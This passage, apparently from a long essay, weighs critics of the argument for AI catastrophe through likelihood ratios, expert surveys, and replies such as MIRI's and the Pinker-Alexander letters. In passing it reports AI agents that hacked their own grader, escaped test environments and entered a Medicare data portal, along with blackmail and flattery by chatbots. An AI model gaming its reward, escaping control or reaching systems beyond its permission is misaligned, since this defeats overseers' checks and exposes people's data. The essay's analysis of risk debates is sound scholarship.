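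The details of Amodei's plan suggest that it could both help and hurt Anthropic. The company has already taken voluntary steps towards the principles he wants to make law, so complying would probably cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. But he is also asking for a government veto over his own company's training while that government is openly hostile to it. The waiting period would apply first to whichever company had the strongest model, and Anthropic is among the most likely to have it. The rules are for companies at the frontier, so small start-ups would largely escape them, but a challenger trying to reach the frontier would not.

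Legislators could reduce the risk of regulatory capture without deciding whether Amodei is sincere. They could have the government choose and pay the evaluators, set penalties large enough to hurt the biggest companies, and ask smaller developers and outside researchers to comment on the rules before they take effect. The companies' reactions to these measures would also be better evidence of their motives than anything their leaders have written, because a company that mainly wanted protection from competitors would have good reason to oppose the measures.

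## When the character of a group counts against what it says

Calling people cultists, salesmen or hoaxers doesn't answer their argument, and logic textbooks describe two mistakes of this kind. An ad hominem argument attacks the speaker instead of what the speaker said. The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false only by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé, for example, said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing, when he saw a snake seize its own tail. A daydream is an unreliable source of chemistry, but other chemists confirmed in the laboratory that benzene is a ring.

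Kekulé's habits would have mattered much more if he had asked his colleagues to take his word for it. Most people have to take somebody's word for much of what they believe about AI, so the textbook rule covers only part of the problem.

### Argument and testimony

A listener can check the reasons in an argument, but has to trust the speaker when the only evidence is testimony. A reader can look for gaps in Carlsmith's argument without knowing who he is or who employed him. When Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, outsiders mostly had to take his word for it. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are largely testimony too, because they depend on judgement that nobody else can fully inspect.

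A group's character affects how much others should trust its testimony. If people in AI safety circles played down complaints of misconduct, as several women alleged, outsiders have a reason to doubt what those people say about their own community. But the complaints are not evidence against the premises of Carlsmith's argument about AI risk.

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a group has a 60 percent chance of raising the alarm if AI is going to escape human control, and a 20 percent chance if it is not. The ratio is 3. A listener who initially thinks loss of control is 10 percent likely, or has odds of 1 to 9, should multiply those odds by 3 after hearing the alarm. The new odds are 3 to 9, or 25 percent. These figures are made up, but the method works with any others.

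| What the listener hears | Combined ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning from a group with a ratio of 3 | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| A warning from a group that would give it whether or not it was true | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Two independent warnings, each with a ratio of 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 to 9 | About 31% |
| The same two warnings, when one source copied the other | 2 | 2 to 9 | About 18% |

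A critic who shows that the group would give the same warning whether or not the danger is real brings the listener's estimate from 25 percent back to 10, but no lower, because this removes the group's support for the claim without refuting it. To bring the estimate below 10 percent, the critic must either offer separate evidence against the danger or show that the group is more likely to give this warning when it is false.

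There are good reasons to put the ratio close to 1 for some of the best-known people who warn about AI. The YouTuber daveshap, in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, argues that people who warn of doom get famous for it and then mistake the attention for proof that they are right. He includes himself, as a former member of the AI safety movement who found going viral "intoxicating". He thinks most of these people believe what they say, but their sincerity doesn't move the ratio far from 1 if audiences reward alarm whether or not it is justified.

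### Cegłowski's outside arguments

The discussion so far assumes that listeners can tell a good argument from a bad one. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, doubted this in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb and posted on his website, Idle Words. He asked his audience to imagine visitors in robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare. After an hour of conversation, their case seems irrefutable. A listener who judges the argument on its merits, which Cegłowski calls the inside view, should join them, but one who takes the outside view would turn them away because of their beads, their remote compound and the way they speak in unison.

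Cegłowski supported this with an essay by Scott Alexander. As a young man, Alexander found one crackpot history after another convincing, even though they contradicted each other. He concluded that he could not put much trust in feeling convinced.

This argument is better than an ordinary ad hominem because it is about the listener's limits as well as the speaker's oddness. Being convinced has a likelihood ratio, like any other evidence. If a very clever speaker could persuade someone of 90 percent of true claims and 60 percent of false ones, the ratio is only 1.5, and being convinced should raise that person's confidence in a claim from 10 percent to about 14 percent.

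The rest of Cegłowski's case is weaker. He lists several "outside arguments", including these:

- **Grandiosity:** believers think trillions of future lives are at stake, so no other problem seems worth working on.
- **Religion 2.0:** atheists get to believe in a god by imagining that they will build one, and the cause is urgent and needs money.
- **AI cosplay:** powerful people in Silicon Valley start to behave like the scheming AI they imagine.

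Cegłowski introduces the list by asking what kind of person the belief turns someone into. Most of the items are therefore about the effects of believing, which can be bad even if the belief is true. Astronomers who correctly predicted an asteroid strike might also become grandiose. Besides this outside view, he gives 11 objections to the substance of the argument.

Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). MIRI had an obvious interest in the outcome, but conceded that looking like a crank is some evidence against a person. Its main reply was that this evidence stops mattering much once a listener has heard the person's reasons. Anyone can insult a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 as easily as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5, but showing that a claim implies 0 = 1 works only against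 the second. In terms of the table above, an objection that works equally well against true and false claims has a ratio of 1.

MIRI took this too far with its example of Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder whose wheat is often said to have saved a billion lives. If he had predicted that, the outside view would have led people to dismiss him. But almost everyone who promises to save a billion lives will fail, so a funder who knew nothing about wheat would be right to start out doubtful. Listeners can rely on a speaker's reasons instead of the speaker's reputation only as far as they can check those reasons.

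Cegłowski opens with a story from 1945, when physicists preparing to test the atomic bomb wondered whether it could set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere. They calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety, and they understood nuclear reactions well enough to trust the answer, so nobody had to consider what kind of people were worried. No such calculation exists for superintelligence, which is a good reason to care more about who is giving the warning, and an equally good reason to care about who is giving the reassurance.

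MIRI's reply also listed five propositions, and its author said he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he stopped believing any of them. One is that a system can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent. Cegłowski's visitors in robes offer nothing comparable, and a critic who wants to change minds at MIRI could start with that list.

### The appeal to failed apocalypses

Just Tech lists more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, none of which has come true. This record is the simplest outside argument against the next such prediction. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule of succession estimates its chance of happening on the next trial as (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). With no successes in 200 trials, the chance that the next prediction comes true is 1 in 202, or about half a percent.

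That is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing else about a prediction, but evidence can change it. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 22 would raise a probability of half a percent to 10 percent. MIRI replied to Cegłowski that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost, and that the way to win the bet was to study physics and engineering.

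The starting figure also depends heavily on which predictions are counted. Many failed predictions of apocalypse came from scripture or private revelation. Scientists' warnings about new technologies seem a closer match, and their record is mixed. Nuclear explosions did not ignite the atmosphere, as some physicists had feared they might, but the chemists who said that gases in spray cans would damage the ozone layer were right. The list also cannot include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

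A more recent version of the argument concerns the years since 2023. daveshap pointed out that the six-month pause never took place and "nothing bad happened either". How much this counts depends on what somebody had predicted:

- Suppose a theory gave a 90 percent chance of disaster within two years. Two quiet years have a ratio of 0.1, and a listener who gave the theory 10 percent should now give it about 1 percent.
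- Suppose a theory gave only a 5 percent chance of disaster in those two years, because the danger comes from more capable systems. The ratio is 0.95, and the listener should go from 10 percent to about 9.5.

Failed predictions with dates are therefore strong evidence against the people who made them, including the young Yudkowsky, but only weak evidence against the core argument, which has no date. daveshap also saw no sign that AI was becoming more dangerous, but he wrote that before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

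### What AI researchers think

If only rationalists feared AI, discrediting them would remove nearly all the testimony that AI is dangerous. The obvious test is to ask experts outside their community. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has done this four times by surveying people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. The newest results, from a 2024 survey, are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The earlier rounds are covered in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace (2022), and AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which also contains a defence of the method.

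| Survey | Researchers | Chance of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Median 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction |
| 2022 | 738 | Median 5% from AI in general, 10% from failing to control it |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| 2024 | 1,580 | More than half gave at least 10% |

The 2024 figure comes from Alexander, who adds that 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The 2024 figure may not reflect a real increase, because one version of the question already had a median answer of 10 percent in 2022 and 2023.

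The basic question in 2023 was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this question. Their mean estimate was 16.2 percent, far above the median of 5 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers. Other respondents saw a version limited to the next hundred years, or one about humans failing to control AI.

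Only 15 percent of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, so worried researchers might be overrepresented. But the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. More importantly, people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 percent. If committed believers had dominated the survey, its results would probably look more like those from a public event on the subject at Harvard, where the audience gave a mean of 50.5 percent before the event began.

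Respondents who have barely considered a question are unlikely to have copied their answer from LessWrong, but they are also unlikely to know much about the subject. Some may write "5 percent" when they mean "probably not". In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

Small changes of wording can also produce very different answers. *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a LessWrong post, complains that respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047 but not to automate every occupation until 2116. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed its questions and to its links with effective altruism. The survey's questions are not independent of the AI safety community, even if the answers are.

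A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that extinction was not their main worry. AI Impacts points out that this survey had a response rate of only 4 percent. The two results are compatible anyway, because someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

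AI Impacts says that the forecasts from its surveys may not be reliable, but that they disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Hinton's estimates of the danger have ranged from 10 percent to more than 50. In 2023 he said he had come to think digital systems might learn better than brains, partly because many copies of a model can share what each has learned. Bengio also changed his mind after seeing what ChatGPT could do, and Alexander quotes him as saying he "regretted his life's work".

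LeCun disagrees with both. He has argued that today's language models lack abilities that even a cat has, and that intelligence does not make something want to dominate others. These arguments challenge the first and third premises of the core argument, and they deserve an answer regardless of how much LeCun's company is worth.

The testimony of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun settles less than either side suggests. Suppose Hinton's and Bengio's warnings each have a likelihood ratio of 2, and LeCun's reassurance has a ratio of one half. If all three judged independently, the combined ratio is 2, and a listener who starts at 10 percent moves to 18 percent. If Bengio and Hinton influenced each other so much that they count as one witness, the combined ratio is 1, and the listener stays at 10 percent. Anyone who quotes Hinton as an authority should therefore mention LeCun too.

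### How much of the concern is borrowed

Some outside concern does come from rationalist writing. Nick Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky's work in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Cegłowski mentions Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among the people its argument persuaded. Neither was an AI researcher, so their warnings add little to Bostrom's. Newer polls are harder to interpret for a similar reason, because respondents may have been influenced by warnings in the news. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. The report came in November 2026, when Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay had been in the news for two months.

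But the basic worry is much older than the rationalists, and it predates Yudkowsky's birth in 1979. As MIRI pointed out, Stanisław Lem, the novelist Cegłowski recommends as a cure for AI alarm, had a character in *The Investigation* (1959) describe military computers that keep demanding their own expansion while human control over them declines. A year later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who build a machine they can't interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want, which is close to the second premise.

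The 2016 survey also suggests that researchers were not just repeating what they had read. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, was central to Yudkowsky's early warnings. Half of those asked thought the argument for it was more likely wrong than right, yet the median researcher still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent.

The outside experts are therefore best treated as a second source that partly copied the first. With the made-up ratios in the table, a listener's estimate would then be between 18 and 31 percent. If a critic showed that the rationalists' own testimony was worthless, the part of the experts' concern that did not come from the rationalists would still count as evidence.

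## Whether the critics answer the argument

A critic who shows that rationalists would raise the alarm whether or not AI was dangerous has given readers a reason to ignore their word. But the core argument remains, and anyone can check it without trusting a rationalist. To show that it fails, a critic has to pass a test with four parts:

1. State the premises fairly, without replacing them with sillier ones.
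2. Deny a particular premise.
3. Give a reason for denying it.
4. Meet the reply that defenders usually make.

Marc Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals because it is not alive passes the second and third parts but fails the fourth.

Many critics are not trying to refute the argument, so it would be unfair to fault them for failing to. Someone who thinks the wrong people are shaping AI policy has to support a claim about people, and that claim could be true even if all four premises are true. Critics go wrong when they use evidence about people to draw a conclusion about AI.

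### Critics who start with the community

Duncan published "Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse" eight days after Jacob Coxon resigned. He thinks readers can't realistically judge how serious the warning is without understanding the people who give it. One of his first scenes is the Secular Solstice of December 2025, when nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley music hall with a band and a 28-person choir. The chandeliers dimmed one by one, and at the darkest point the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told the room in a breaking voice that he didn't think "we're gonna make it". Arnold puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50 percent and thought this might be the last Solstice.

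The scene is good evidence that the fear is sincere. It also gives outsiders a reason to put less weight on these people's agreement, because friends who grieve together may find it harder to change their minds. But how seriously to take a warning depends mostly on whether it is true, and people would sing the same songs whether or not the danger was real.

Duncan's evidence is better suited to the question in his last heading, "Who checks the checkers". He describes a community whose alumni staff the AI companies, the safety institutes and the charities that decide what "AI safety" means. Amodei wants outside evaluators to inspect the companies. If those evaluators share friends and donors with the people they inspect, or are married to them, the public has good reason to want some evaluators from outside the community. Independent evaluators matter even more if AI is as dangerous as Arnold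 believes.

*Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) is also mainly about the regulator. Greenwood asks readers to imagine that when consumer drones arrived, America had ignored aviation engineers and instead paid young graduates and bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and fly drones into people. These "Drone Safety Researchers" go to the same parties as the drone companies' employees. When real drones hit passenger jets and fall on shoppers, the researchers treat it as a trivial irritation.

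As an argument about AI, the joke is circular. Nobody is spending billions to give dogs thumbs, whereas several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, and AI's abilities have grown quickly. Greenwood also has the researchers dismiss anyone who asks how the dogs would do it as a technically illiterate fool. Some people in AI safety may behave like that, but Carlsmith and others have explained their reasoning at length, including the objections to it.

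The joke works better as an argument about regulation. Greenwood's sensible officials in khaki trousers know about accidents, have no social ties to the industry and spend years on dull procedures. Greenwood also points to public worries about jobs, data centres and scams, and suspects that AI companies want something like a cartel overseen by friendly researchers. Drone rules are an imperfect model because aviation experts could learn from crashes that left most of the world unharmed, while the AI argument is partly about whether people would get a second chance.

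*AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026) is the harshest of the three essays. It opens with "These people shouldn't make policy", so it too has a narrower aim than refuting the core argument. Gyges calls the field's centre "a sex cult started by a fan fiction author", meaning Yudkowsky, and everyone else in AI safety "in effect, a smokescreen" for that centre.

Gyges gives good evidence of Yudkowsky's influence. In February 2023 Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when few took the subject seriously, and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Musk and Yudkowsky both attended two conferences in 2015, and Musk co-founded OpenAI that December. But this influence does not make everyone else a smokescreen for Yudkowsky, including Geoffrey Hinton, who spent decades working on neural networks.

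The essay cites two posts by an OpenAI employee known as Roon. When asked why people in AI rarely engage with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Roon answered that they were too deep in "their sex cult and their high horse" to be taken seriously. In the next post he called Yudkowsky one of the century's most powerful philosophers and said he took what Yudkowsky says "quite seriously". Gyges finds this pair of opinions extremely common. The opinions are consistent, because someone can disapprove of how a philosopher lives and still think the philosopher's argument deserves an answer. Roon's insult isn't evidence that the group is a sex cult. The misconduct reports of 2023 would be a better reason than the insult to keep particular people away from power.

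### Critics who argue about AI

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, so they have an obvious interest in being allowed to continue. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* still examines the premises much more closely. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because they could find no single text that unites the AI safety community. The choice was reasonable, but the book's position is far more certain than most of the field's, so an objection to it may not refute a more cautious version of the argument.

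Their first target is the second premise, that an AI's aims may differ from those its makers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Nobody could have predicted that natural selection would produce humans who love ice cream, they argue, and nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it has more power. Barnett and colleagues answer in three steps:

1. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains little information compared with a brain and nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime.
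2. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains an AI model through many small adjustments, acts directly on every parameter in the network.
3. Training is therefore more like a human brain learning than like evolution, and its results should be easier to predict. A child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

This objection seriously weakens the analogy with evolution, but it weakens the second premise less, because engineers can adjust every parameter and still reward the wrong thing. The simulated agent that put a bucket over its head also learned through direct adjustment of its parameters.

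Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from real systems in the book's online appendix. They list blackmail and cheating by Claude models, antisemitism from Grok, excessive flattery from ChatGPT, and chatbots that drove users to delusion. They think this is what "alien drives" would look like. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item is a recognisably human vice, and that such behaviour is rare. They add that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem willing to do, should accept an AI that is morally similar to them.

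The best answer came from a commenter on a copy of the essay posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, who called the word "alien" a red herring because a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous. The second premise requires only that the aims differ from the intended ones, so ordinary human ambition would be enough.

Barnett and colleagues also complain that no observation could count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence of what it wants, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss the kindness of a colleague who brings biscuits to the office in the same way, since the biscuits might be part of a plot to poison everyone. They argue that nobody should believe in such a plot without specific evidence of it.

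If a well-meaning AI and a devious one would each behave well in nearly every conversation, good behaviour does little to show which one we have. The biscuits seem innocent mainly because people have long experience of colleagues, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI. But Barnett and colleagues are right that proponents of a theory should say in advance what would count against it. The most useful evidence comes from situations where the system would benefit from misbehaving, especially if it has reason to think nobody is watching.

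Some of that evidence came after their essay. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hack their own grader. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward by cheating, as one of the more plausible future risks. The attack therefore supports the second premise, but it fits their view of AI at least as well as it fits a plot to kill everyone.

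The critics also weaken their case by making two complaints that conflict. They say that no evidence could refute the theory, but also that it would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely if ever see. If the second complaint is right, the theory does make a prediction, and its defenders have been slow to admit that the prediction failed.

Barnett and colleagues also criticize the book's claim that engineers get only "one try". The book says engineers can test their ideas while an AI is weak, but the ideas must work the first time once it is strong enough to win. They doubt that the change is so abrupt. They point out that Microsoft can't simply be switched off but can't take over the world either, and argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage in which people can find and fix problems. OpenAI made its models much more controllable between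 GPT-1 and GPT-5 in this way.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare gradual AI progress to enslaved dragons that grow up slowly and, once mature, nod to each other and roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues reasonably answer that nobody knows how dragons mature. A commenter on the forum offered a better defence, arguing that some kinds of deception may not appear until a system is capable enough to carry them out. If so, engineers could test weaker systems for years and learn little about the problem.

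The time between generations also matters. If engineers need three months to find and fix a serious fault, they have time for four rounds of repair when a new generation arrives every year, but none when one arrives every two months. Gradual progress helps only if people can keep up with it, so Amodei's report that AI is speeding up its own development counts against relying on repair alone.

Barnett and colleagues end by calling the book's method theology. They mean that the book develops untestable theories about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, supports them with parables, and ends in a choice between salvation and extinction. They don't mean that it sounds religious, and they warn readers not to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares as religious leaders. Because readers can check this comparison against the book, it is fairer than one based on candles and group houses. One of the book's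 three parts, for example, is about a fictional AI called "Sable."

A milder response is that the book presents one worldview and the ordinary-technology view is another. Each has its own assumptions, standards of evidence and values, so a reader can find either convincing but can't hold both in mind at once. This may well explain why the two camps misunderstand each other, but it doesn't show which premise is false. It also makes the choice look starker than it is. Soares puts the chance of extinction above 95 percent if anyone builds superintelligence, while Carlsmith accepted the same chain of reasoning but had enough doubt about each step to arrive at about 5 percent.

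*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, addresses the argument itself rather than the weaknesses of one book. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning what it can do to the world. A new method has to become a product, and then people have to adopt it, which tends to take years in fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine. They argue that an AI that pursued a badly worded goal without common sense would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a large one. Its operators can also limit its permissions, monitor it and install fail-safes, so safety need not depend entirely on its aims.

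This mainly challenges the fourth premise. The standard reply is that a deceptive system would do well at the small jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and think researchers can learn to detect it. They may be right, but the escapes from test environments in summer 2026 gave reason to be careful about permissions. However, people found the breaches and the damage was limited, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect when a new technology goes wrong.

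Their point about slow adoption is weaker for AI research, the use that matters most for the first premise, because an AI company doesn't need a hospital's approval to use its own model to work on the next one.

Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, takes a similar view of control but blames the people who warn about AI risk for making control harder. Korman begins with an OpenAI agent that, on 18 June, got into a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed Medicare's public inbox. The government said it had no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's health records.

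Korman thinks this kind of failure is the real danger. If superintelligence means an AI clever enough to get past any security, then by definition nobody can contain it. People who define it that way will treat security as a minor concern and put all their hope in alignment. Korman cites Soares's fear of an AI that could start "from almost nothing" and end up with nuclear weapons, and Roon's opinion that containment won't work in the long run.

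This is a good objection to anyone who makes the fourth premise true by definition, but Carlsmith leaves open whether AI systems will be able to resist correction. Korman also overstates how much the warnings neglect ordinary safety measures, since one of Coxon's complaints was weak safety work. An engineer can work on both alignment and security, and better security would allow more time for the alignment research that Korman's opponents want.

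### The Pinker and Alexander letters

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued against predictions of AI catastrophe since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Scott Alexander challenged him on X on 20 September 2026, and Pinker became the best-known critic to have a long public exchange with a defender of the argument. Alexander said Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and offered to debate him anywhere, at any time.

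Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined the debate in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He thought formal debates reduce complicated questions to two sides, reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. He said he had taken part in only one with an audience vote, which his side won. He apologised for any accidental offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

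On 6 October, Alexander (2026) agreed in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that debates are bad for finding the truth. He wanted one anyway because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was "dishonorable". He would have enjoyed reading Pinker's sentences aloud on stage and asking "Really? *Really?*" after each one. On 23 November, Pinker used those words as the heading for the first part of a much longer reply.

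Part of the dispute is about personal attacks. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who say, that men fear AI because they are men and that people with unconventional lifestyles can't be trusted. Pinker denied making personal attacks and distinguished attacking an idea from attacking a person. He had blurred that distinction a little in a comment that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), where he said the people worried about AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and EA communities. Of the two, only the habit is relevant to the argument.

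Alexander quotes Pinker's first argument in full before answering it. Pinker thinks doom scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals, through dull and clever humans, to a superintelligence that knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. It is also limited by what it knows, and it can learn only by observing the world and doing experiments.

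Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still and at some point pass humans. He accepts that progress will eventually level off but sees no good reason to expect that to happen just below human ability. He also argues that general intelligence is not unique to humans. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*. Researchers have found something like it in rats, primates and birds. The AI models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

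This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence can't be compared across systems. It doesn't show that a single underlying ability causes the pattern in AI, because each generation of models usually gets more data, computing power and training together. But the first premise doesn't need a single ability. An AI that was much better than people at science, strategy and persuasion would be powerful even if it were very bad at folding laundry, so Pinker could be right about mechanisms and still be wrong about the larger argument. Carlsmith's version also doesn't require an AI that knows everything.

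Pinker's point about experiments is harder to answer with examples of clever models. Alexander mentions that an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A mathematician can settle such a question without a laboratory, but designing a drug or a weapon requires finding out how real molecules behave, which takes time and equipment. The need for experiments would slow an AI down, particularly in the fastest versions of the story, though it would not stop an AI that could run laboratories or hire people to run them.

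**Whether intelligence brings a drive for power.** In their 2022 discussion, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Pinker disagreed about how far AI would improve. Commenters on a copy of the discussion, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, seized on Pinker's remark about people who imagine that an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". One commenter, a great fan of Pinker's books, was sad that Pinker had spent years in the debate without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence.

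Pinker's remark is a sound reply to films in which a robot wakes up and wants to rule. Human ambition is a product of evolution, and nothing about solving equations creates it. But the third premise is that power is useful for many goals. A capable agent with a budget to meet would have reason to collect debts even if it had no lust for money. Thorstad's objection, that an AI might not pursue power far enough to disempower humanity, is better because it addresses what defenders claim.

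Pinker has also argued that nobody would give an AI a single goal. *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019) contains his defence against an attack by Émile Torres. Pinker is probably right that no sensible company would tell a powerful machine to do nothing but make paperclips. But the fear behind the second premise is that engineers will intend a long list of good values and instil something else. In AI 2027, the scenario Pinker attacks in his November letter, the AI first cures most diseases and ends poverty, which is not how a paperclip machine would behave.

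Pinker and Alexander have carried this dispute further, according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the novelist's voice. Pinker considers it a safeguard that AI depends on people for chips and electricity. Alexander expects people to hand over control voluntarily. The disagreement is now about the fourth premise, and the answer depends as much on how companies and governments behave as on how AI does. Pinker is right that today's AI cannot keep running without human workers, but that protection would shrink if people let AI operate more of the power stations and factories, as they might well do to save money.

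Pinker reports that Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. He compares this to Marco Rubio's odds of winning the 2028 Republican nomination, which a prediction market puts lower. According to Robbins, Pinker dismisses numbers like Alexander's as "moods with decimal points".

The comparison with Rubio is imperfect. People who trade on the nomination will win or lose money when the party chooses a candidate, so they have a reason to be careful, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Pinker said in September that bets should be about predictions people can check, and defenders of the argument could make more predictions of that kind. Forecasters can be graded on events that come sooner, for example with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if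 it didn't). Lower scores are better. If an event occurs, someone who gave it an 80 percent chance gets (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and someone who gave it 20 percent gets 0.64. A good record of predicting AI's abilities would make a forecaster's view of extinction more credible, although it would not prove the view correct.

Refusing to give a number does not avoid the problem. "Preposterous" is also a judgement of probability, and a much more confident one than Alexander's. To see how far apart the two positions are, suppose that the risk depended on four equally likely premises, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

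| Overall chance of catastrophe | Chance of each premise |
|---|---|
| One in three | About 76% |
| One in five | About 67% |
| One in 1,000 | About 18% |

Someone who calls the risk preposterous must either doubt every premise or be nearly certain that one is false. In a 2023 comment that Marginal Revolution quotes with some sympathy, Pinker describes the argument as "one dubious assumption after another". But a series of dubious assumptions can still leave a higher risk than most people would accept from an aeroplane, so Pinker needs to identify one that is false.

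**Failed predictions.** Alexander goes through several of Pinker's old forecasts and says Pinker was already sceptical of further progress in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 the two disagreed about why language models failed at questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander expected larger models to get them right, and Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially".

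These forecasts were poor, which is a good reason to give less weight to Pinker's intuition about what AI can't do. But they have no bearing on what goals an advanced AI would have or whether people could control it. Someone could have been wrong about every new model since GPT-2 and still be right about the third premise.

People who warn about AI risk have also made wrong predictions. Yudkowsky once expected superintelligence around 2008 or 2010. Barnett and colleagues add that he and Soares neither foresaw language models nor expected that systems as capable as today's would be so easy to make friendly. The mistake about friendliness bears more directly on the danger than Pinker's mistakes do, because it concerns alignment. Pinker pointed out that the year in AI 2027's title was about six weeks away, but he acknowledged that the forecasters' median estimates were later. Both sides have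 been wrong mostly where they were most confident. Pinker was wrong about how far AI would improve, and Yudkowsky about how soon it would become dangerous.

The exchange has sometimes strayed from the argument. Robbins describes a clash over whether AI can suffer, in which Pinker calls concern for machines "depraved" and Alexander compares sceptics to surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic. Whether AI can suffer doesn't affect the four premises. Robbins gives Pinker a narrow win on points but thinks the public sees only "a frightened man and a calm man". Robbins has a point, since readers who remember only their tone would miss how much the two agree. Pinker published his first letter under a line that calls the dangers of AI real, and Robbins notes that both men want regulation.

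The table records how each critic does on the test. A blank does not count as a failure if the critic mainly argues about people or policy.

| Critic | Main aim | Premise denied | States it fairly | Gives a reason | Meets the usual reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duncan | To judge the warning by who gives it | None directly | – | – | – |
| Greenwood | To have other people regulate AI | The first, through ridicule | No | A comparison with dogs | No |
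| Gyges | To keep the community out of policy | None directly | – | – | – |
| Korman | To put security first | The fourth | Only the most extreme version | Yes | Partly |
| Barnett and colleagues | To show that the book lacks evidence | The second and fourth | Yes, for the book | Yes | Partly |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | To show that people can keep control | Mainly the fourth | Yes | Yes | Partly |
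| Pinker | To show that doom scenarios are preposterous | The first and third | Partly | Yes | Not on the drive for power in 2022 |

### How well defenders answer their critics

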